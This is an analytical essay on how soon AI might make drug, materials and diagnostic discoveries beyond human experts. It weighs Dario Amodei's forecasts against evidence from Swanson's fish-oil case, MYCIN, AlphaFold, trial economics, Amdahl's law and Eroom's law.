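# How soon AI will find drugs, materials, strategies and diagnoses that human experts miss

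## What it means for AI to go beyond human experts

Researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose drugs and materials, search for winning strategies and mathematical proofs, and diagnose disease. Some scientists and AI developers expect that within a few years these systems will make discoveries that human specialists have missed. Others think that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and hospital routines will make progress much slower, or that current systems lack abilities needed for discovery. People on all sides use the phrase "beyond experts" for two quite different achievements.

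AI can go beyond human experts in two ways. The first is to outperform them by scoring higher than specialists on questions with known answers. MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, did this when it named the right disease more often than practising doctors in published case records. The second is to find something new, meaning a drug candidate, material, strategy, proof or diagnosis that no person had proposed before the system did. Adam, a robotic laboratory that studied what the genes of yeast do, provided an early example. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, selected experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments with robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, though he led the project and so is not a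 neutral judge.

An AI result goes beyond human experts if specialists in the field, working on the same problem with the usual tools, did not reach it. Recovering known results does not show that a system can make new discoveries. BACON, a program of the 1970s and 1980s, recovered the forms of well-known scientific laws by fitting equations to numerical data. This is part of what discoverers do, but the laws were already known. A new result can also fall short if it is new only because nobody had looked for it.

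### Kinds of system

A narrow model is a system trained for one kind of task. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A language model is a general system, trained on text and often images, that answers questions and reasons in words. A science agent is a language model set up to carry out several research steps itself, such as reading papers, proposing hypotheses and analysing data.

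The boundaries between these categories are blurred. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, sorts research systems in much the same way, but adds a category for systems that also operate laboratory equipment and treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum of increasing autonomy. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, gets them tested by experiment and revises them in light of the results, so a language model that writes a research paper does not automatically qualify. He also points out that people choose a predictive model's problem, training data and measure of success in advance. When a narrow model finds something new, much of the discovery may lie in someone's decision to apply it to that problem.

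### Four steps of evidence

Claims about AI discovery rest on evidence of very uneven strength, and it helps to sort that evidence into four steps.

1. A higher test score: the system beats specialists on questions with known answers.
2. A find new to experts: the system proposes something that no specialist had proposed.
3. Independent validation: other people confirm the find by experiment, proof check, trial or patient outcome.
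4. A changed outcome in the world: patients recover who would not have, or a manufacturer adopts the material.

Test scores are the most plentiful evidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Jedlička reports that leading models often scored below 10% on it in early 2025 and that newer ones had passed 40% by June 2026. That is fast progress, but the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find what experts miss.

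A computer can easily propose something new, so a list of a thousand novel candidates is weak evidence until someone has tested a fair sample. Testing is often the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, which limits the gain from speeding up the others. Testing time depends on the field. A computer may check a formal proof in minutes, while a drug needs years of trials.

A system can also skip a step on the scale. One that reads X-rays as well as a good radiologist finds nothing new to experts, but it could change outcomes in a clinic that has no radiologist. The scale ranks the evidence for a claim, so a system that ranks low on it can still be useful.

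### Measuring a diagnosis and testing a drug

Two numbers describe how well a diagnostic test works. Sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 20 of them have the disease. At a sensitivity of 90%, the test flags 18 of the 20 and misses two. At a specificity of 95%, it clears 931 of the 980 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 49. The test therefore flags 67 people, of whom only 18, or about 27%, have the disease.

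If 500 sick and 500 healthy people take the same test, it flags 450 of the sick and 25 of the healthy, so about 95% of the alarms are right. Only the people taking the test have changed. This is one reason to distinguish a retrospective study, which uses past cases whose outcome is known, from a prospective study, which uses new cases as they arise. The designers of a retrospective study can choose the mix of cases, and they often include a much higher share of sick people than a clinic would see. Flagging more people is also an easy way to raise sensitivity, but it lowers specificity, so a report that a system "catches more cancers" than doctors means little without both numbers.

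Drugs go through three stages of testing in people. Phase I trials mainly check safety, Phase II trials look for first signs of benefit, and Phase III trials are meant to prove benefit in large groups. Success rates vary with the disease and the years counted, but as a rule of thumb, about half of the candidates that enter Phase I pass it, roughly three in ten pass Phase II, and nearly six in ten pass Phase III. About nine in a hundred therefore pass all three, before any regulator has ruled on them. Phase II is the hardest stage because it is usually where a mistaken idea about the disease is exposed. Passing Phase I shows that people can tolerate a drug, but it is little evidence that the computer or chemist was right about what the drug would treat.

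### Three ways a machine could see what people miss

The simplest way for AI to go beyond human experts is to search a set of possibilities too large for people to examine. A small protein of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. A computer can't go through them all either, but it can quickly estimate which few are worth making and improve the estimate as results come in. Eve, Adam's successor, worked this way in early drug discovery. According to King, each round of compound tests determined which compounds the robots would test next. The weak point is the rule used to score candidates. If the rule is slightly wrong, a longer search will turn up more candidates that rank high because of the error.

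AI can also go beyond experts by detecting patterns in data that people cannot perceive. In the 1970s the Stanford program Meta-DENDRAL learned from examples how to interpret mass spectra, which chemists use to infer the structure of a molecule. Deep-learning systems now do something comparable with medical images and astronomical data. A radiologist looks for signs she has learned to recognize, while a model fitted to a very large number of scans with known outcomes can use any regularity that predicts the outcome, even one too faint or scattered for people to see. Some of these regularities have nothing to do with disease, such as a mark left by the scanner at the hospital that treats the sickest patients. Only tests on data from other hospitals can distinguish them from real signs of disease.

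The remaining route is to join facts from literatures that nobody reads together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic demonstration in 1986 with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up. One group of medical articles reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Another reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (Swanson, 1990) later explained that such literatures do not refer to each other, although their arguments together support a conclusion that neither supports alone.

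Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes the method in general form. It starts with a disease C and a substance A that no article has linked to C. A search lists the terms B that occur both in the titles of articles on C and in the titles of articles on A. An expert then discards accidental overlaps and keeps the terms that suggest a mechanism by which A might affect C. Swanson used the same reasoning to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine. Each result is a hypothesis that, as Bekhuis stresses, still needs an independent test such as a clinical trial.

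The computer's part in this is easy to overstate. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* notes that Swanson analysed the titles by hand. He and Neil Smalheiser later automated part of the procedure in a program called ARROWSMITH, which needed a hand-made list of several thousand words to ignore. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* revisited the original cases with an automatic ranking, which placed fish oil 1,025th among the candidates for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. A ranking by a statistical measure of association put both lower still. Those rankings came from an open-ended search that started from the disease alone, which is not how Swanson had worked. A machine could therefore generate the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, but it would have ranked a thousand others higher, and picking out the right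 one took judgement.

A controlled trial at Albany Medical College soon tested the hypothesis, and Swanson (1989) cited it as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes 32 patients who took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew which. The investigators cooled the patients' fingers and timed the onset of an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying illness, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack at the six- or 12-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease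 did not benefit.

These are small numbers, and the difference between five in 11 and one in nine only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. Twenty years later, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled the randomised trials of such treatments for Raynaud's, including three of essential fatty acids, the class that includes those in fish oil. It found no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements, though most of the trials were old and of poor quality. Bekhuis writes that clinical researchers have validated much of Swanson's work. That seems generous for fish oil. The link was new to experts and one small trial supported it, but there is still little validation and no sign that it changed outcomes for patients at large.

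The same case shows how a field can move back down the scale. Bekhuis observes that developers of later literature-mining systems usually tested them on whether they recovered Swanson's early links. Researchers in the field already knew those links by then, so success counts only as a score on known answers.

### MYCIN, or good advice that nobody used

In the 1970s a Stanford team built MYCIN, a program that selected antibiotics for severe infections by applying several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test on ten difficult meningitis cases, chosen by a physician who did not know how the program worked. For each case, the study compared prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, three less senior colleagues and the doctors who had actually treated the patient. Eight specialists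 from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, whose individual scores ran from 42.5% to 62.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80. On a more objective measure, whether the drugs would have worked against the germ that doctors eventually identified, MYCIN succeeded in all ten cases, as did three of the faculty members and the treating doctors. The study was unusually careful for its time, but it covered only ten cases and its ratings relied on expert opinion. The raters might well have counted a treatment better than any they knew as a mistake, so the study could show MYCIN outscoring specialists but had little chance of showing that it went beyond their knowledge.

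Doctors never used MYCIN routinely on patients. Its developers had stopped work on it by the time the evaluation appeared, and according to their retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, they never ran the test on hospital wards they had planned from the start. Another of their chapters, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, gives the reasons. Two of the project's infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, money to extend the knowledge base was hard to get, and the team had become more interested in newer designs. But they could have tried the program in a clinic with little extra effort, and they held back because they expected doctors to reject it. Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already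 held. On a busy machine this could take 30 minutes or an hour. Within five years new antibiotics had made the program's knowledge badly out of date. The team designed its successor, ONCOCIN, around the routine of a cancer clinic. It replaced a form that doctors were already filling in by hand, took them five to seven minutes, and went into limited use in 1981. ONCOCIN was an exception among medical programs. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found few programs, if any, with an active role as consultants to physicians, after decades of promises that computers would soon help with difficult diagnoses.

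## The case that such finds are only a few years away

The people who expect AI to conquer disease within about a decade mostly work for the companies that build it. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, predicted in August 2026 that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, has raised the possibility of an "end of disease" within the next decade and suggested that AI could cut ten years of drug discovery to a few weeks, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. His colleague Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, expects AI to enable dozens of Nobel-worthy breakthroughs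 within five years, though in the same passage he calls predicting more than a few months ahead "a fool's errand".

All three have a commercial interest in the claim. Anthropic sells Claude to drug makers and filed to offer its shares to the public in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs develops drugs. Amodei has at least set out his premises in enough detail for others to check them.

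### Amodei's argument

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei counts his forecasts from the arrival of "powerful AI". He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could exist as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set that question aside to ask what it would do for science.

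Amodei starts with an idea from economics, that an air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He applies it to intelligence, asking how much extra intelligence would speed up a given task and what would then hold the task back. The possible limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, so smarter physicists might not get much further. He expects such limits to slow progress a lot at first, then less as AI finds ways around some of them, for example by replacing an animal experiment with one on cells.

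Amodei concedes that biology suffers from several of these limits. He is still optimistic because he estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are techniques for measuring or altering living things. He lists CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. Such techniques let every later researcher see or change something that was previously out of reach. Amodei thinks most of the rest of medicine follows from these discoveries, so progress depends mainly on how often they are made.

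He gives several reasons to think that more intelligence would raise that rate. The same few researchers often make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects often began as low-budget afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so a large AI workforce could pursue hundreds at once. He infers a rate at least ten times today's, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, and calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

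The AI Amodei has in mind does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and deciding which experiments to run. He stresses that this is more than a better tool for analysing data. Current use is more modest. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes agents taking on analysis, annotation and coordination, in work that Anthropic's head of life-sciences partnerships says Amodei's essay inspired.

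### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Suppose a discovery needs five experiments in sequence, and each takes a year because the animals need that long to age. A faster thinker can plan the next experiment in an afternoon but still has to wait five years for the last result. A thousand teams working on unrelated problems would also wait five years, but they would produce a thousand results. Extra intelligence can therefore multiply the number of discoveries made in a decade while hardly reducing the time each one takes. For this reason Amodei is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, that AI could bring 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one.

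Waiting for experiments limits how much AI can speed up a single project. If thinking takes up half the time and experiments the other half, even instant thinking only doubles the speed. A tenfold gain would require thinking to take up nine-tenths of the time, which it doesn't in most laboratories. So the tenfold rate depends mainly on running more projects at once and needing fewer rounds of experiments in each. Amodei expects many projects to run in parallel because he thinks many discoveries are independent. In a footnote, he adds that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and so narrow the next one to the key questions. But running ten times as many projects would take roughly ten times the benches, animals, and technicians or robots, which faster thinking does not supply.

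Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that clinical trials, which many people regard as the worst delay, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics partly support this, since a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. He points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says won approval in nine months, and allows about a year for a drug that works really well. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* recounts that his father died of hepatitis C a few years before antivirals that cure around 95% of patients became available. Drug makers dispute how far such cases generalize.

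Some of the sharpest early criticism came from people who thought Amodei too cautious. One reader of his essay on the forum LessWrong saw no reason why AI should stop at roughly the level of the best humans. Another doubted that anyone could be sure the bottlenecks were unavoidable, given more intellectual labour than civilization has ever spent on any topic. Amodei had anticipated this in another footnote. He expects AI to help build smarter AI, but thinks this will help science less than people imagine, because something other than intelligence will by then be in short supply.

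### How well the premises hold

The claim that a few techniques drive most of biology is plausible, but "more than half" is a guess, and people identify the great techniques only after they have succeeded. The claim that medical advances mostly follow from these techniques ignores how long they take to follow. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program a CRISPR enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen site, but regulators first approved a treatment based on it, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. That treatment works very well, so a weak effect cannot explain the eleven-year delay. Ten times as many new techniques in the 2030s would therefore not necessarily produce ten times as many cures that decade.

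Repeated success by the same people is also ambiguous evidence of skill, because a first discovery brings money, students and equipment that make a second more likely. Support from other scientists can be scarce too. Amodei himself notes that mRNA vaccines came late partly because the scientific community did not support the person working on them. Somebody already had the idea, so more good ideas would not obviously have helped.

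His CRISPR example matters most to his argument, but it looks weaker on inspection. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium and did not know what they were for. Biologists did not notice until the mid-2000s that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, because only then did databases hold enough sequenced genomes to compare. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the repeats belonged to an immune system. Biologists in the 1980s therefore did not know about the immune system, and much of the 25-year delay was spent collecting data and making the discoveries in between. Quicker minds might have saved some of the five years after 2007, and perhaps a few before.

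Hindsight also makes it easy to forget that a microbiologist in 1990 had a great many unexplained oddities to choose from and no sign that the repeats would matter. The automatic ranking for Raynaud's disease had a similar problem, leaving fish oil among many other candidates. A fairer test of Amodei's premise would give a model only the papers published before 2005 and see whether it singled out the repeats as worth years of work.

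Still, some discoveries do fit his description. Swanson needed no new data or equipment to connect fish oil with Raynaud's. Nobody knows how many such connections remain, or how many are worth as much as CRISPR, though Amodei thinks there are hundreds.

The premise that most discoveries are independent seems sound for a first round of work, since researchers can start many projects with the tools they have now. It is less sound over a compressed century, because discoveries can depend on techniques that must be invented first. The designers of the COVID-19 vaccines, for example, needed the virus's genome sequence, which they got through fast sequencing. Much of what biologists would achieve in the 2080s presumably depends on techniques that would not be invented until the 2050s or later, and a compressed century would have to fit those successive generations of technique into ten years.

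### AlphaFold as the proof of principle

Amodei cites AlphaFold as evidence that AI can already solve important biological problems much better than people, though he calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. The sequence is easy to read, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take years and, as Kohli notes, hundreds of thousands of dollars.

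AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to change together probably touch in the folded chain. It combines these clues with what it learned from known structures to compute a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable the prediction is. Its main test came in 2020 at CASP, a competition to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The developers reported in *Nature* the following year that the median error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one that scientists have catalogued.

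This result surpassed what experts could do. Specialists had tried for decades to compute protein structures from sequences, and an independent blind test confirmed that AlphaFold did it far better. But a structure alone is not enough to develop a treatment. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single static structure, although proteins move, and Kohli lists how proteins change shape and what roles they play as open problems. AlphaFold 2 also does not predict whether blocking a protein would help a patient, or what else a drug would do in the body. Those gaps matter because, as the first section explained, mistaken ideas about a disease are a main reason drugs fail in Phase II.

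Later systems fill some of the gaps. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, released in 2025 by researchers at MIT and the company Recursion, also estimates how tightly a small molecule will bind to its target, which chemists need to know when they choose which compounds to make. DeepMind's AlphaGenome, introduced the same year, takes a long stretch of DNA and predicts how changing a single letter would affect gene regulation. This could help explain why a mutation outside any gene makes people ill. Each system covers another step between a gene and a medicine, but none of them predicts how a whole patient will respond.

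How far AlphaFold's success will spread depends on what made it possible. Kohli says protein folding suited AI because it had an enormous number of possible structures, a clear measure of success, and many examples from decades of painstaking experiments. Alzheimer's disease also presents an enormous number of possibilities, but researchers still argue about its cause, and a trial can take years to show whether a drug slows it. Amodei complains that clean biological data are always scarce. He answers that powerful AI would invent the instruments to collect them, but AlphaFold did not do this. AlphaFold therefore supports only the narrower claim that AI can move very fast once people have spent decades measuring the right thing.

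### The argument from trends

*Machines of Loving Grace* took powerful AI as given. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why he thinks it is near. He and his co-founders were among the first to track scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He writes that three years earlier AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and that it is now making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. If the trend continues, which he says is not certain, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" in at most a few years. He adds that Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on its own successors. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart school pupil to the beginnings of doctoral and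 professional work within about a year or two of when he expected.

The best-known measure of this trend comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Amodei cites a result of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR reported in May 2026 that the strongest models were at the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. Going from four hours to 2,000, about a working year, takes nine doublings. If the trend holds, that would take three years with a doubling every four months, or a little over five years with a doubling every seven.

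Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for research. A project of ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if nothing caught the errors along the way. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related work, where a computer can check the answer and a failed attempt wastes little, whereas a failed mouse experiment wastes months. Somebody also already knew that each task had a solution, so the measure cannot show whether a model would choose a problem worth a year's work.

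Test scores have the same limitation, though the rapid rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to reconcile with the view that progress has stalled. Both trends are decent evidence that AI will soon do much more of the research that happens at a computer. They help estimate when the period in Amodei's forecast might start, but are almost no help in estimating how fast biology would advance after that.

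### "Relics of the past"

By the summer of 2026, Amodei was admitting that the public had heard enough promises. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, quotes him as saying that the claim that AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliché than it is inspiring". Amodei wrote that actually curing it would work.

Amodei made his boldest public forecast in a video that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026 for investors in its share offering. He names cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and says that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026) reports in *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called such a timetable impossible. In a letter to investors, Anthropic's seven founders are more guarded and write that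 AI could "potentially" cure these diseases.

In October 2024 Amodei had already described a world without most disease 7 to 12 years away, on what he called an aggressive timeline. That range ends in late 2036, as does the decade in the video. But the video leaves out a condition in his essay, which counted 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2030 and the progress then takes the full ten years, the date slips to 2040. The essay also made exceptions for some rare cancers, for damage that Alzheimer's has already done, and perhaps for mental conditions rooted in the structure of the brain.

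Even compressing a century of progress into a decade might not cut cancer death rates by the 95% that Amodei considers possible. He notes that these rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. He is therefore counting on AI to beat the old trend by more than his own factor of ten, at least for this disease. On 19 November, when the shares began trading, he again made his forecast conditional. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* quotes him as saying that "sufficiently powerful AI" could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. He added that results so far were early and that clinical trials still take time.

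## The case that experiments, trials and institutions set the pace

The drug makers and doctors who reject Amodei's timetable mostly accept that AI is useful, and many already pay for it. They doubt that more intelligence would bring cures within a decade, because each medicine still needs testing in people, and laboratories, hospitals and regulators change slowly. Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, called "randomized human proof" the "long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest.

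Some of these critics are hopeful themselves. Karl Lauterbach, who called Amodei's ten years impossible, said as German health minister in January 2025 that he expected medicine to cure cancer and dementia, or at least make them rare, within 20 to 30 years, partly because of AI, according to ExtremNews' *Lauterbach*. His range runs from 2045 to 2055, roughly 10 to 20 years after Amodei's date. Guzmán's *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción* reports that he again granted that AI can help treat these diseases in his reply to Amodei.

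Drug company executives have been blunter. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said a technology executive's claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years was "complete BS". He said that Vertex had used about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug, according to Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. He does think AI is useful as a scientist's "copilot", according to newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*. Aliza Apple, who runs a Lilly programme that lends the company's AI models to smaller firms, said of people who promise to cure everything, "It would be great for them to cure one", according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery* (20 November 2026).

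Leiden's result is hard to interpret without knowing how long the 50 companies had, or how many drugs Vertex's own chemists would have found in the same data. Most drug candidates fail, whoever proposes them. Established drug makers also have a stake in the argument, and GSK's chief scientific officer told reporters that he views Anthropic as "another competitor". Vas Narasimhan has interests on both sides, because he runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. According to ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, he told the *Financial Times* that scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, so models have much less to learn from than they do in language or computer code. Nobody can measure such a percentage, but the comparison suggests why a model might write good software and still fail to predict what a drug will do.

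### How much faster discovery can help

Narasimhan estimates that a new drug takes about 12 years on average. Suppose a company spends five of them on discovery and laboratory work and seven on trials and regulatory review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the five years shrink to six months and the whole path takes 7.5 years, which is 1.6 times as fast. If discovery took no time, the path would still take seven years, which is about 1.7 times as fast. The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is that if a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 5/12, so no value of *s* can bring the total above 12/7.

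The savings that drug makers report fit this pattern. Novo Nordisk told CNA that AI had cut the cycles of designing, making and testing new molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each cycle from eight weeks to four. That shortens the work from about 64 weeks to 12, making it more than five times faster, but takes only one year off the 12-year total. Novartis said that the average time from project start to drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Recursion, a company founded on AI, designed a cancer drug in about 18 months against an industry average of about four years, according to Mint's *The quest to use AI to help find new drugs*. Sanofi's head of computational research expects to save 20% to 25% of early discovery time within two years and perhaps half within five.

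These are the companies' own figures, and nobody ran the same projects without AI for comparison. The savings are still believable, and they are large for the people doing the work. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago who helped count the AI-enabled drugs in development, expects many more of them to enter trials over the next few years, but he does not expect regulators to approve them any sooner.

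A small percentage gain in a slow step can save as much time as a large one in a fast step. *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions* (Fick and Erman, 2026) reports that GSK aims to speed up all its trials by 15% with digital and AI tools that help enrol patients and collect data. If that took 15% off the full seven years, it would save about a year, as much as Novo Nordisk saved by going five times faster. Novartis used AI to choose hospitals for a 14,000-person heart trial, which reduced a task that usually takes four to six weeks to a two-hour meeting. But the trial still had to run long enough to show whether patients had heart attacks or strokes. Skipping a step may matter more than speeding one up. Sanofi saved at least a year on an asthma treatment by using AI to justify skipping a study of which dose to give.

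Amodei replies that better drugs would need smaller and therefore shorter trials. The leukaemia drug imatinib offers some support for this. It went from its first patient in 1998 to US approval in 2001, because nearly all patients in the early phase of the disease responded to an adequate dose. If testing took three years and discovery took six months, developing a drug would take 3.5 years, a 3.4-fold speed-up. The 1.7-fold ceiling therefore holds only if AI finds the same sort of drugs sooner.

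Even a drug with a large effect can need a large or long trial. A company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000. And a trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia has to last long enough for dementia to appear in the people who did not get the drug.

As Amodei points out, companies can also raise output by running more projects in parallel. MSD credits AI with doubling its development pipeline in two years, according to Business Standard's *Global pharma uses AI to speed drug timelines, but adoption remains uneven*. The industry-wide increase has been slower so far. Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing in March 2026, compared with about 117 eight months earlier. Each extra candidate needs its own trials. In October 2026, KSL put the industry's spending on human testing at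 about $140 billion a year. Testing twice as many candidates, if they were chosen no better than today's, would require roughly another $140 billion a year and twice as many volunteers.

### Why choosing well matters more than designing fast

If 10% of the drugs that enter trials are approved, a company needs ten programmes on average for each approved drug. If the rate doubles to 20%, it needs five. That roughly halves the total cost and the number of patients in trials of drugs that are never approved.

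Suppose, for simplicity, that each programme costs one unit for discovery and two for trials, and that one in ten produces an approved drug. Each approved drug then costs 30 units. Free discovery would cut this to 20, while doubling the approval rate would cut it to 15. Real programmes vary in cost, and those that fail early cost less than those that fail late. But free discovery would save more than a doubled approval rate only if discovery made up more than half of the total cost.

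Narasimhan expects AI to cut average development time from 12 years to eight within a decade, and to raise the success rate of drugs entering human trials from 8% to 12%. The higher success rate would reduce the number of programmes a company needs for each approved drug from 12.5 to about eight. He says that AI already saves up to two of the four years that early discovery usually takes, so much of the rest of the four-year reduction would have to come from later stages. For that to happen, regulators would have to believe that companies can predict a drug's behaviour in the body well enough to make do with smaller trials. These gains would be the industry's biggest improvement in decades, but they would still fall far short of a tenfold acceleration.

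Current models are weak at some of the predictions that would raise the success rate. Alex Devereson, who follows AI in drug development at the consultancy McKinsey, told the *Wall Street Journal* that about a quarter of mid- and late-stage failures come from "off-target" safety problems, in which a drug does something unintended elsewhere in the body. He said today's AI struggles to predict them.

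### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell has the longest run of evidence for doubting that better tools bring more drugs. He trained as a neuroscientist, analysed drug companies for investors and now runs a small one. In 2012 he and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is nearly seven halvings in the sixty years to 2010, so the cost of each new drug rose about a hundredfold. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

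Drug discovery tools improved enormously over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and that new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Scannell therefore asks why AI should raise the industry's output when those advances did not. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he says that output per dollar stopped falling in about 2010 but has been roughly flat since.

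His original explanation had four parts. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of cheap old ones. Regulators ask for more evidence after each scandal and rarely relax their requirements later. Companies got used to solving problems by adding money and staff. And researchers overestimated how much they would gain from molecular biology and from testing ever more compounds. The first two would have raised costs however good the tools were, so the trend does not prove that the tools were useless, and costs might have risen further without them. But it does show that one step can improve a billionfold without visibly changing the number of drugs that result.

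### Predictive validity

Scannell has since put more weight on the laboratory models, such as cultured cells and mice, that researchers use to decide which candidates to take forward. About nine in ten projects fail in human trials, and nearly all of those presumably did well in such models first. A model's predictive validity is the correlation between the scores it gives a set of candidates and how those candidates do in a more decisive test, ultimately in patients. It is 1 if the model ranks the candidates perfectly and 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

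Scannell and Bosley treat the scores and the true results as two bell curves with a given correlation between them. The table shows the results of their method when one candidate in 100 would work in patients. Each figure is the share of chosen candidates that would work if a laboratory takes forward only the best-scoring one in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

| Predictive validity | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
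|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

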